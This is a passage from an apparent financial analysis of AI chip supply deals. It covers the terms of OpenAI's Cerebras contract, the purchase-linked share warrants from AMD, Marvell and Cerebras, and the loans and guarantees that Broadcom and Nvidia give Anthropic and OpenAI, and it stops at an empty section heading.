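Tom's Hardware suggests that Cerebras must fund the extra capacity well before OpenAI pays for it. The length of that gap depends on the notice period. With two years' notice, Cerebras could wait for the order before committing to most of the spending. With six months, it would have to secure sites before knowing whether the order would come, because a new building and its power connection take years.

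The wording also determines how the option affects other developers. If Cerebras has to hold the capacity until OpenAI decides, the option gives OpenAI priority that could last until 2030. If Cerebras may sell the capacity in the meantime, other customers lose much less. OpenAI can decline the option without breaching the contract, but once OpenAI exercises it, Cerebras would normally have to supply that capacity just as it must supply the rest of the order.

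### Late delivery, poor service and termination

If Cerebras fails to meet its obligations, it may owe OpenAI refunds or service credits, which reduce later bills. It may also owe damages for breach of contract. OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement if delivery is late or service failures reach an agreed level.

The right to terminate in part is especially useful to a buyer. OpenAI could punish a delay by dropping the late tranche, without losing compute that its products already rely on. The right also gives OpenAI leverage in negotiations over a missed deadline, because Cerebras may accept a lower price to keep the tranche. Cerebras has no similar way to end the lease on a building it rented for OpenAI.

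Cerebras also cannot always pass its losses on. It warns that a data-centre owner's delay may not excuse its own, and that any penalty the owner pays may not cover what Cerebras owes its customers. An earthquake may release a supplier from its duties without releasing Cerebras. Lawyers call contracts "back-to-back" when a company's duties to its customer match its suppliers' duties to it. An assessor can test for this by checking whether each promise to the developer is matched by a supplier's promise of the same amount by an earlier date.

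### The loan that supports the contract

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion to speed up construction and manufacturing. Cerebras (2026) dated the loan to January in its first-quarter results. The customer is financing the supplier, the reverse of the deals in which Nvidia backs companies that use its chips.

The loan carries interest of 6 percent a year, or $60 million a year on the full amount, although OpenAI may waive the interest under some circumstances. Cerebras starts to repay the loan after it delivers the last of the initial 250 megawatts. It pays equal instalments over three years but must finish by 31 December 2032, so it gets the full three years only if it starts by the end of 2029.

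OpenAI can use the loan's early repayment conditions to enforce the supply contract. If the contract ends for any reason other than a material breach that OpenAI fails to correct, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance immediately. OpenAI can also tell the bank that holds the money to stop following Cerebras's instructions. Certain "trigger events" have the same consequences, so an assessor should find their definition. If OpenAI ended the contract over late delivery, Cerebras could lose its expected revenue and owe $1 billion at the same time. If Cerebras ended it because OpenAI had persistently failed to pay, that would not trigger early repayment.

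The threat was much greater when the companies signed than it is now. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had about $702 million in cash and cash equivalents, which was less than the loan, and another $406.5 million in marketable securities. By the end of June 2026, after its share sale, it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments (Cerebras, 2026). It could now repay OpenAI and continue building. Like any lender, OpenAI bears the risk that the borrower fails before it repays.

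### The warrant and its vesting conditions

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy 33,445,026 Cerebras shares for a total of about $334. Exercising the whole warrant would give it roughly 13 percent of the company, based on the shares outstanding after the listing. The shares have no votes. OpenAI could convert them into ordinary shares with one vote each, but even then it would have held less than 1 percent of the votes at the time of the listing, because earlier shareholders hold stock with 20 votes a share.

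OpenAI has to earn the shares by meeting conditions that Cerebras sets out in the prospectus under "Vesting of Shares Underlying the OpenAI Warrant". According to Machine Herald, the full warrant depends on OpenAI buying 2 gigawatts, which equals the 750 megawatts already ordered plus the entire option. If so, OpenAI cannot earn all the shares with its existing order, and it has a reason to take up the option even when another supplier offers a similar price.

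If the warrant's shares vested in proportion to purchases, OpenAI would earn about 12.5 million shares for the first 750 megawatts and about 1.7 million for each further 100 megawatts. Real schedules often have uneven steps or conditions unrelated to purchases, so an assessor should use the vesting schedule in the filing to calculate how much the warrant lowers the price. OpenAI would not breach the warrant by buying too little, but it would not receive the unvested shares. The supplier's existing shareholders bear most of the cost, because each new share reduces their stake in the company.

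OpenAI had exercised little or none of the warrant before the listing. Cerebras reported issuing 3,682,000 non-voting shares between the end of 2025 and the prospectus. Another customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, received 3,513,491 of them by exercising two warrants in full, which leaves at most about 168,500 for anyone else. An assessor can look for later exercises in the notes on shareholders' equity in the quarterly reports. The warrant charges that Cerebras deducts from revenue do not show whether OpenAI has taken any shares.

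### Limits on sales to OpenAI's competitors

Cerebras discloses that its agreement with OpenAI, like some of its other customer agreements, restricts it from supporting, collaborating with or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of the customer. It warns that these exclusivity provisions may stop it from doing business with leading AI companies. A sale in breach of them would normally expose Cerebras to damages or a court order, and if OpenAI terminated the agreement as a result, the loan could also fall due.

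An assessor needs the list of names, the products covered and the end date to judge how much the clause restricts. A ban on selling one type of hosted service to two companies for a year would matter far less than a ban on selling any Cerebras hardware to any leading developer until 2030.

Despite the clause, Cerebras signed a term sheet with Amazon's cloud business in March 2026 and later made agreements with Oracle and Microsoft. All three sell compute to other firms, so the contract's wording on resale is important. If Anthropic were on OpenAI's list, for example, that wording would determine whether Anthropic could rent Cerebras machines through Amazon.

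Amazon also negotiated protections. Its term sheet with Cerebras is binding on price, exclusivity and minimum capacity, even though the companies still had to agree on the full contracts. Cerebras therefore owes capacity to at least two large customers. If it runs short, it may first serve the one whose contract has the heavier penalties.

Cerebras may also have given customers early access to its output in return for money. The prospectus mentions advance payments from two customers and the loan from OpenAI, and says such capital helped to "provide access to a significant portion of our initial production volumes". The sentence is ambiguous, but its most likely meaning is that the customers who advanced the money receive those machines. Converge Digest reports that Cerebras was directing more of its production to its own cloud to meet large contracts, which left fewer machines to sell as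 hardware. OpenAI can therefore have priority in practice even if no clause grants it.

The companies have also agreed to design future models together for future Cerebras hardware, but that agreement doesn't cover the design of the chips. Cerebras acknowledges, though, that customers in general may influence its product plans by requiring particular features, which can take a lot of engineering work and may not suit other customers.

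### The missing promises from Cerebras's suppliers

As of May 2026, Cerebras had promised OpenAI several years of capacity, but the companies that make its machines had not made similar promises to Cerebras. It bought nearly all of its manufacturing and components through purchase orders, often negotiating the price for each order. These orders secure only the quantity a supplier has accepted. Nvidia, by contrast, has multi-year contracts for memory.

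The largest gap was with TSMC, which makes every Cerebras wafer but had made "no formalized long-term supply or allocation commitments" to the company. TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice or raise its prices. It also supplies much larger competitors of Cerebras, some of which may have contracts that give them priority in a shortage.

Cerebras could not easily move to another foundry, because it worked with TSMC to develop the process that connects the areas of a wafer into one processor, and another manufacturer would have to develop its own. Wafers also take a long time to arrive, and the number of usable ones varies, so Cerebras must order and pay before it is certain of its revenue. If wafers did not arrive, OpenAI's remedies would still apply in full, and Cerebras might have no claim against TSMC for not accepting another order.

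The position seems to have improved since then. In August, Cerebras said it had secured the TSMC wafers it needed for continued growth. It had also added production lines at three contract manufacturers and expected its manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold during 2026. An assessor would want to know whether Cerebras secured the wafers through a long-term contract or only through larger purchase orders, because only the contract would protect deliveries in 2028.

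Cerebras also avoids some of the worst shortages. Its current chip doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's CoWoS packaging or the 3-nanometre production lines that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are competing for. A buyer worried about those inputs can reduce its risk by adding Cerebras as a supplier, but the buyer would still depend on TSMC.

### Deliveries since the listing

Problems with the buildings caused the first serious delay. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, a German account of the company's third-quarter filing, reports that by the end of September 2026 Cerebras had delivered less capacity to OpenAI than agreed, and that the delays could last into parts of 2027. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, blamed land, power connections and construction, and said chips were not the cause.

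OpenAI has been earning credits since 1 October, and each day of delay shortens the term for the late capacity. Suppose the term shrinks by one day for each day of delay. If a 100-megawatt tranche with a four-year term arrived 90 days late, Cerebras would lose about $164 million of revenue before any credits, because it could not add the missing days at the end. Cerebras may have agreed to this rule in the original contract or in a later amendment, so an assessor should check the attached documents for an amendment.

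Bob Komin, Cerebras's chief financial officer, called the expected credits relatively small. The company has already subtracted them from its remaining performance obligations, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. That total still rose from $25.4 billion at the end of June to $26.1 billion at the end of September. More than half of it comes from OpenAI, according to the financial site TheStreet, which the German article cites.

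Revenue gives a rough idea of how much capacity is running. Cerebras earned $144.9 million from cloud and other services in the third quarter, excluding warrant charges and pass-through costs, which is an annual rate of about $580 million. Even if OpenAI had paid all of it, that would buy only about 65 to 109 megawatts at the prices in the table above. The true figure could be higher if the $20 billion includes data-centre costs, or lower because other customers also use the cloud, but it is probably well short of 250 megawatts.

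Credits do not replace compute that a developer needs for a product. In August, OpenAI previewed Ultrafast, a faster service for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad launch, as Feldman acknowledged in CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. OpenAI's business with Cerebras still grew from the second quarter to the third, and the contract remains in force.

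Cerebras has yet to do most of the work it has contracted for. It aims to triple its revenue in 2027, which CNBC estimates would bring it to about $2.85 billion. At that rate it would take about nine years to earn the $26.1 billion already under contract, so deliveries will have to be much larger from 2028. Zacks reports that Cerebras expected new data-centre capacity to start opening in December 2026, with most of the expansion in 2027.

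An assessor counting OpenAI's future compute should therefore include only the 750 megawatts, with later dates than the contract set.

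## Valuing the shares a chip maker gives its customer

The net cost of OpenAI's Cerebras capacity is the contract price minus the value of the warrant's shares. The same applies to AMD's much larger deals with OpenAI and Meta. Because share prices move daily, this calculation gives a range of possible discounts.

### How a warrant lowers the price of chips

A purchase-linked warrant takes effect in four steps.

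1. The supplier and the buyer agree a price for the chips, and the supplier issues a warrant that the buyer cannot use yet.
2. The buyer orders chips and pays the full price.
3. When purchases reach a milestone, part of the warrant vests. The contract may add other conditions, such as a minimum share price.
4. The buyer exercises that part, often for a cent or less per share, and keeps or sells the shares.

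Suppose a buyer purchases $1 billion of chips and earns a million shares at one cent each. If the shares trade at $100, they are worth about $100 million, a discount of 10 percent. If they trade at $50, the discount is 5 percent. In general, let *N* be the number of shares that vest, *S* the share price when the buyer sells, *K* the price the buyer pays per share and *Q* the purchases needed to earn them. Then

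discount = *N* × (*S* − *K*) ÷ *Q*.

If *S* is below *K*, the buyer leaves the warrant unused and the discount is zero. The formula ignores the delay between paying for the chips and selling the shares. This delay may last years, and the buyer still has to finance the full price in the meantime.

AMD and OpenAI similarly agreed to treat their warrant as "a sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the report that a listed US company files after a major event.

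### Why a supplier would pay in shares

Giving customers warrants uses no cash, but existing shareholders bear the cost. In the third quarter of 2026 AMD had record revenue of $13.4 billion but only $554 million of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, according to Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026). That quarter AMD booked a charge of about $1.1 billion for its customers' warrants. A cash rebate of the same size would have been almost twice its free cash flow.

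The cost also depends on how well the supplier does. The shares AMD promised will cost its existing shareholders little if its AI chips fail and its share price collapses. They will cost a great deal if the chips succeed, but the shareholders' remaining stake will also have grown in value.

A cash rebate could reward repeat orders just as well, but the warrant also gives OpenAI an interest in AMD's other sales. The partnership includes joint work on software for AMD's chips, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. Better software makes the chips more useful to AMD's other customers, and OpenAI gains if the share price rises as a result.

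A warrant also affects reported profit differently from a lower chip price, which would have reduced both AMD's adjusted earnings and its earnings under standard accounting rules. AMD leaves the warrant charge out of its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 a share in the quarter, compared with $1.46 under standard rules.

AMD's experience suggests that giving one customer a warrant instead of a price cut does not stop other customers from asking for the same. Less than five months after OpenAI's deal, Meta obtained a warrant for the same number of AMD shares at the same price.

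### AMD's deal with OpenAI

AMD and OpenAI signed a supply agreement and a warrant on 5 October 2025 and announced them the next day. The plan covers six gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs across several generations, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 in the second half of 2026. AMD's filing describes a binding commitment only for that first gigawatt.

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total, if it meets several conditions.

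| Condition | What AMD discloses |
|---|---|
| Purchases | The first tranche vests after delivery of the first gigawatt; full vesting requires purchases of six |
| AMD's share price | Targets rise to $600 for the final tranche |
| OpenAI's own milestones | OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise vested shares |
| Deadline | 5 October 2030 |

In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) describes its milestones as those "required to enable AMD deployments at scale". AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and exercise conditions in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell how many shares OpenAI earns for the first gigawatt, what share price that tranche requires or what OpenAI has to achieve.

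Purchases by approved third parties count towards the milestones. For example, if AMD has approved the cloud provider TensorWave, the chips that TensorWave buys to serve OpenAI could earn shares for OpenAI. TensorWave would pay for the chips and OpenAI would receive the discount, so an assessor should check whether their cloud contract passes any of that value back to TensorWave.

OpenAI can also lose shares that have vested. If AMD ends the supply agreement early for cause, or the deadline passes, OpenAI loses all unvested shares and any vested shares for which it cannot yet exercise the warrant.

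### Meta's warrant and AMD's accounting charge

AMD issued Meta's warrant on 23 February 2026. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026), Meta made a binding commitment to buy one gigawatt of chips and can earn 160 million shares at one cent each by buying six gigawatts. The share-price thresholds again rise to $600, and the warrant expires in February 2031. Chips that third parties buy count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates.

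Meta may buy up to $60 billion of chips over five years, according to *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. AMD's filing says Meta's warrant has share-price thresholds. The Reuters report says it has none, but the filing is the better evidence.

Together the two warrants cover 320 million shares, about 20 percent of AMD's current 1.64 billion. If AMD issued them all, OpenAI and Meta would own a little over 16 percent of the company between them. At about $540 a share, the new shares would be worth roughly $170 billion, according to Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*.

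The charge for the third quarter of 2026 was far smaller. Realtid gives $1.097 billion, citing AMD's quarterly report, while Reuters gives $1.07 billion. Either figure is less than 1 percent of what the shares would be worth at $540. AMD records the cost as it delivers chips, and deliveries under the deals have only just begun, so the charge is a poor measure of the discount over the whole contract.

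The charge can also rise without any new sales, because AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price. Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI* reports that Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, attributed the latest charge to the higher share price and to changes in the estimated chance that the customers will meet their conditions. She expects the charge to grow. Existing shareholders' stakes would start to shrink when the customers meet those conditions, and AMD plans to say more in 2027 about when that might happen.

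### Two worked examples

The Cerebras warrant is simpler to value. At the listing price of $185, all 33,445,026 shares would be worth about $6.2 billion. The 2 gigawatts reportedly needed to earn them would cost about $53.3 billion at the first order's price, so the shares would amount to an 11.6 percent discount. At that share price, the discount is probably no larger, because Cerebras describes the first order as worth "more than" $20 billion, and a higher price would make the discount smaller.

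Valuing AMD's warrant takes more care because the filing gives the purchases in gigawatts, with no dollar total. When the companies announced the deal, Hu expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue". AMD later told investors that the deal could bring in well over $100 billion over the next few years, according to a machine-written summary from VectorShift. The example below uses $100 billion for all six gigawatts, and an assessor should replace that figure with a contract price if one becomes public.

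At $540 a share, 160 million AMD shares are worth $86.4 billion, or 86 percent of the assumed purchases. If six gigawatts cost only $60 billion, the most Meta is reported to be spending, the shares would be worth 144 percent of the price, and AMD's shareholders would in effect be paying the customer to take the chips. An error in the purchase total can therefore make a discount look like a net payment to the customer, or the reverse.

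Most of the discount in the example comes from the rise in AMD's shares after it signed the deal. The shares had closed at $164.67 before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. At that price the full warrant would have been worth $26.3 billion, or 26 percent of $100 billion. Even that figure overstates the discount AMD offered, because the final tranche could vest only if the share price more than tripled.

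Because of the $600 target, OpenAI could hold the whole warrant's 160 million shares at $540 each only if AMD's share price had first reached $600 and then fallen. AMD closed at $483.90 on 3 November 2026 after losing more than a quarter of its value in a month, Freedom Bunker reported, so the price was probably above $600 in early October. Whether that meets the target depends on the blacked-out schedule, which may require, for instance, an average price over many days or a high price when OpenAI completes its purchases.

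The table shows how the discount changes under other assumptions. The first-stage row assumes that the customer earns a tenth of the shares in that stage. The first stage is one gigawatt for AMD, at a sixth of $100 billion, and 750 megawatts for Cerebras.

| Case | AMD shares | Cerebras shares |
|---|---|---|
| Full warrant, sold at $540 or $185 | $86.4 billion, 86% | $6.2 billion, 12% |
| Share price halves before the sale | $43.2 billion, 43% | $3.1 billion, 6% |
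| Only the first stage vests | $8.6 billion, 52% | $0.6 billion, 3% |
| Buyer sells everything at once, 10% below the market price | $77.8 billion, 78% | $5.6 billion, 10% |

If the shares vest in proportion to purchases, stopping after the first stage doesn't change the percentage, because the buyer receives fewer shares but has also bought fewer chips. The percentage falls only if later orders earn more shares per chip than earlier ones. In that case, a buyer that stops early pays more for each chip than under the headline terms.

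Selling the shares at once turns the warrant into something close to a cash rebate. The chip buyer avoids the risk of a later fall in the share price but gives up any later rise. A very large sale would probably push the price down, so the table includes a 10 percent loss. OpenAI could reduce that loss by selling each tranche as it becomes exercisable.

If AMD's share price fell, the shares OpenAI already had would lose value, and OpenAI might miss the price targets for the rest even if it bought every chip on time. A slump in AI spending would probably reduce AMD's share price and make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, so the discount could shrink when OpenAI needed it most. Anyone assessing whether a developer can afford its commitments should leave unvested shares out of the developer's resources.

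### Marvell's warrant for Google

Google's warrant from Marvell, a chip company that will design parts for Google's TPU systems, has a much higher exercise price. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), Google can buy up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each until August 2033. About 1.4 million of these vest over the first year regardless of how much Google buys. The rest vest in 240 equal tranches, one for each $500 million of revenue from custom products, so Google would have to spend $120 billion to earn them all. Marvell calls these purchases "discretionary".

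The $12.2 billion at which press reports valued the deal is roughly what Google would have to pay for all the shares. Marvell's shares rose as high as $245.49 on the news, according to Business Standard's *Marvell Tech gives Google right to buy up to $12.2 billion* (2026). At that price Google would gain $38.91 a share, or about $2.3 billion in total, which amounts to a discount of about 2 percent on $120 billion of purchases. The warrant is worth somewhat more than that, because Google has years to decide whether to buy and the share price may rise in that time.

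If Marvell's shares doubled from the exercise price to about $413, Google would gain $12.2 billion and the discount would be about 10 percent. If they fell below $206.58, Google would gain nothing by exercising the warrant. OpenAI's one-cent shares would still be worth something after a similar fall, if they had vested.

The small tranches also weaken Google's incentive to buy extra chips just to earn shares. Each tranche covers about 240,000 shares, so Google loses little by stopping just short of the next one. A buyer whose warrant vests in a few large blocks may order chips it does not need so that it can reach a milestone. Amazon also has purchase-linked warrants. It received one from Marvell in December 2025 for up to 1,045,171 shares, according to a filing reproduced by FinancialReports, and Reuters reports another from Qualcomm as part of a $60 billion chip deal.

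### What the buyer gains besides a discount

A warrant gives the buyer an economic interest in the supplier before it gives any say in how the supplier is run. OpenAI has no votes and receives no dividends on AMD shares until it exercises the warrant, although the number of shares it can buy increases if AMD pays a dividend in the meantime. After exercise it would hold ordinary voting shares, unlike the non-voting ones from Cerebras. All 160 million would be about 9 percent of AMD's shares once issued, enough to affect a close vote but far too few to control the company. OpenAI's right to chips comes only from the supply contracts, not from owning shares in either supplier.

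Unvested shares give OpenAI a reason to keep buying from AMD, as they do with Cerebras. If AMD's warrant vested evenly, OpenAI would earn about 26.7 million shares for each further gigawatt of chips it bought, worth $14.4 billion at $540 a share. A competing chip maker would have to match that value as well as AMD's chip prices. The incentive shrinks if AMD's share price falls, and it ends once OpenAI has earned the last tranche or the warrant expires.

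OpenAI generally cannot transfer the warrant outside its corporate group, but once it has earned shares, it can sell them on the open market, subject to securities law. It needs AMD's consent to sell knowingly to anyone on a redacted list of restricted buyers. To tell whether a developer still has a stake in its supplier, an assessor should therefore look for share sales as well as warrant exercises.

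### Shared interests or weak demand

AMD presents the warrant as a way to align the two companies' interests. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that the vesting of every tranche depends on a rising share price, according to Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025). AMD's shareholders have gained so far. The company was worth about $267 billion before the deal, according to RTÉ, and would be worth about $886 billion at $540 a share. That increase is many times the value of OpenAI's warrant, though AMD's other sales and the wider AI boom also contributed.

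Critics call such deals circular because the supplier helps pay for its own sales. If a chip maker needs to give away a tenth of its shares to win an order, its revenue is weak evidence of what customers would pay without the shares. The warrant supports this reading, since it describes the shares as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. Meanwhile, analysts cited by Reuters say Nvidia still sells every AI chip it can make.

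Demand for AMD's chips seems to have strengthened since then. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told Reuters that incentives played a role in some sales but that pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia was more important. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* reports that AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and that the company expects total revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027. But the data-centre figure includes ordinary server processors, so it doesn't measure how well the AI chips would sell without warrants.

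Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle also use AMD's new AI systems, but some of their orders are also imperfect evidence. AMD agreed to invest in Anthropic as part of their deal. Microsoft and Oracle rent computing power to OpenAI, so some of their purchases may count towards OpenAI's warrant.

The most likely explanation is that AMD needed a large incentive in 2025 to win its first order on this scale, and that its chips have since become easier to sell. The best test would be orders that earn the customer no shares and involve no investment from AMD. Purchases by OpenAI and Meta beyond the first gigawatt each is committed to buy would be weaker evidence, since they can still earn shares on them.

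## Assessing loans and guarantees from the chip maker

A warrant lowers the eventual cost of chips, but the developer still has to pay the full price when they arrive. Chip makers can help with that payment through supplier finance, which is money or credit that a seller provides so that a customer can buy or lease its products. It can be a loan, a guarantee or an investment in the customer's shares. In OpenAI's loan to Cerebras, the customer lent to the chip maker instead.

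### Following the money

| Form | What the chip maker provides | How the money comes back | Who loses if the developer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Cash or delayed payment | The developer spends it on chips or on rent for them | The chip maker |
| Guarantee | A promise to cover part of a lender's or landlord's loss | The lender pays for chips, or the landlord builds a site for them | The chip maker up to the guaranteed amount, then the lender or landlord |
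| Equity investment | Cash in exchange for shares | The developer can spend the cash on chips | The chip maker, which ranks behind all the developer's creditors |

Suppose a chip maker spends $3 billion making accelerators and sells them to a developer for $10 billion. If it lends the developer the full price, the $10 billion comes back as payment for the chips, and the chip maker reports a sale. If the developer fails before repaying anything, the chip maker writes off $10 billion. In cash, it has lost only the $3 billion it spent on production, less whatever the used chips fetch. The other $7 billion is profit that it reported but never collected.

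A guarantee brings in outside money. A bank might lend $10 billion to a company that buys the chips and leases them to the developer. If the developer fails when the company still owes $8 billion, and the used chips sell for $3 billion, a chip maker that guaranteed the whole debt pays $5 billion but still makes $2 billion on the order.

With an equity investment, the chip maker might put in $2 billion while the developer raises the other $8 billion elsewhere. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its $2 billion but keeps the payment for the chips, so it is $5 billion ahead.

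An assessor should therefore ask how much of the price came from outsiders who would lose their money if the developer failed. In these examples, that amount is $8 billion with the equity investment and zero with the loan or the full guarantee.

### Broadcom's loan to Anthropic

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its five-year TPU lease, about a third of the $125.2 billion rent, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, a Reuters account of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic would borrow by selling convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. Broadcom may choose another company to provide the money.

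The loan is expensive. The notes carry 9 percent interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune's reading of the updated prospectus. If Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and the notes can convert into shares at 85 percent of the market price. On the full $42 billion, annual interest would rise from about $3.8 billion to about $5.5 billion, and conversion would give Broadcom shares worth about $49.4 billion.

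Banks would charge Anthropic much less. With an investment-grade credit rating, it would pay 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate on its $15 billion bank credit line, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The notes therefore look more like an emergency reserve than cheap financing meant to encourage chip purchases. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its share listing, which took place on 19 November.

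In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. Anthropic cannot spend that money freely, so an assessor should subtract the balance from the cash available for rent. Through the account, Anthropic's own money also covers some of Broadcom's risk.

The default terms are the most dangerous part of the arrangement. Anthropic warned investors that certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately. The same defaults would limit its use of the $42 billion to pay those obligations, so the loan could become unavailable when Anthropic most needed it. An assessor should check what counts as a performance default, because Anthropic might cause one without running out of cash. Pausing training would not by itself end its obligation to pay rent.

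Anthropic could probably survive such a demand today. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Before raising its share price, it expected another $84.6 billion after fees from its listing and a private share sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), for a total of more than $200 billion. The danger will be greater later, because about $830 billion of its total commitments falls due after September 2027.

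Anthropic also disclosed that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. Broadcom decides on prices and hardware, and it may also have a say in what happens if Anthropic misses a loan payment. It could, for example, forgive a late payment in return for a larger chip order. Anthropic did not report that Broadcom had done this, but an assessor should check whether a dispute over the loan would let Broadcom delay deliveries.

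### Broadcom's guarantees for Anthropic's chips

Broadcom also guarantees debt of the special-purpose companies that lease TPUs to Anthropic. Apollo and Blackstone financed the first such deal, Big Sky, which raised $35 billion, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter. On 26 October 2026 Broadcom announced another deal, worth $63 billion, which works in four steps.

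1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company, which buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom.
2. The company leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.
3. Anthropic pays rent. It can cover eligible quarterly payments by selling notes to Broadcom.
4. The company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

If Anthropic can use the notes to cover rent on this equipment, Broadcom could be lending Anthropic the money to repay the lenders who paid for Broadcom's chips. Anthropic's use of the notes is therefore worth checking in each quarterly report.

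If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any gap between what the equipment sells for and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount. UA.News puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion. The table shows how the outcome depends on the resale value of the chips. It assumes that the equipment is worth $63 billion when new, that the debt falls evenly over five years and that Anthropic defaults after two. Anthropic would then owe $37.8 billion, of which Broadcom would guarantee $27.4 billion.

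| Yearly fall in the equipment's value | Sale price | Broadcom pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30.9 billion | Nothing | $6.9 billion |
| 50% | $15.8 billion | $11.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 70% | $5.7 billion | $21.7 billion | $10.4 billion |

Blackstone would be among the first lenders to lose money, because it is providing second-lien debt, which the company repays only after the banks' senior debt. Broadcom's guarantee protects the senior lenders.

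Lenders seem to care a lot about that protection. Most of Big Sky's debt had Broadcom's support, and the deal received an investment-grade rating, although Anthropic had no published rating. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned down $4.6 billion of notes without Broadcom's backing and said they had not received a detailed look at Anthropic's finances. They may have refused more because of the missing information than because of a low opinion of Anthropic.

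The loan and the two guarantees total up to $114 billion in support for one customer, almost as much as the roughly $115 billion of AI chip revenue Broadcom expects in fiscal 2027. Broadcom is unlikely to lose the whole amount, because the chips would have some resale value and any notes used to pay rent would also reduce the debt it guarantees.

Outsiders had to match several documents to connect the financing to Anthropic. Broadcom named Anthropic in its April filing when describing the compute, but wrote only "a customer" when describing the financing, as capefearadvisors noted in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. An assessor who searches a supplier's filings only for the developer's name could miss the guarantee. Matching dates, lease lengths and equipment across documents is more reliable.

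### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's guarantee supports buildings and power for OpenAI at a campus developed by SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank. The chips are a separate expense. OpenAI plans to use 8 gigawatts at the site, but Nvidia's $105 billion cap covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia may choose to support the rest, which would raise the cap to about $198 billion at the same rate per gigawatt.

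*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, Nvidia could take over the lease, ask SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. Nvidia would then pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovered. If the minimum for one building were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

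Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares this to a car lease, in which someone promises what the car will be worth at the end. The comparison explains the calculation but understates the guarantee's connection to OpenAI. Nvidia owes nothing as long as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia's filing also refers to the "guaranteed minimum value of a lease", as quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). Nvidia's risk depends on both OpenAI's solvency and the demand for large data centres in Ohio.

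OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays under the guarantee. This promise offers little protection, although The State of AI reports that several outlets presented it as reassuring. Nvidia would be asking for money from a company that had just failed to pay its rent. If creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back $600 million of the $3 billion in the example.

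The $105 billion cap is large even for 4.25 gigawatts. That capacity would rent for about $8.5 billion a year at 22V Research's price for a powered building without chips, so the cap would cover roughly 12 years of a 20-year lease. Nvidia's obligations could end earlier if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating or ends a lease under its terms.

In return, Nvidia gets a site reserved for its products. Nvidia (2026) describes itself as the campus's exclusive provider of AI compute infrastructure. Dina, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the exclusivity covers only the first half of the site, and Avcioglu mentions "limited exceptions" even there. An assessor should check the contract before assuming that competitors can't supply the remaining 3.75 gigawatts. Whether such exclusivity unlawfully shuts out competitors depends on how much of the market it covers.

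Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion of revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). At a gross margin of 71 percent, Nvidia would earn about $142 billion before overheads and tax, more than it could owe under the guarantee. But it would earn that only if OpenAI paid for all the chips. If OpenAI failed after leasing the buildings but before buying most of the chips, Nvidia could face a large payment with little profit to offset it.

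Nvidia would face other losses at the same time. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose value would probably fall if its main tenant failed. By late July it had also agreed to buy $29 billion of cloud services, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, in addition to its much larger commitments to suppliers. A fall in demand for AI would make all these commitments harder to bear.

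### AMD's investment in Anthropic

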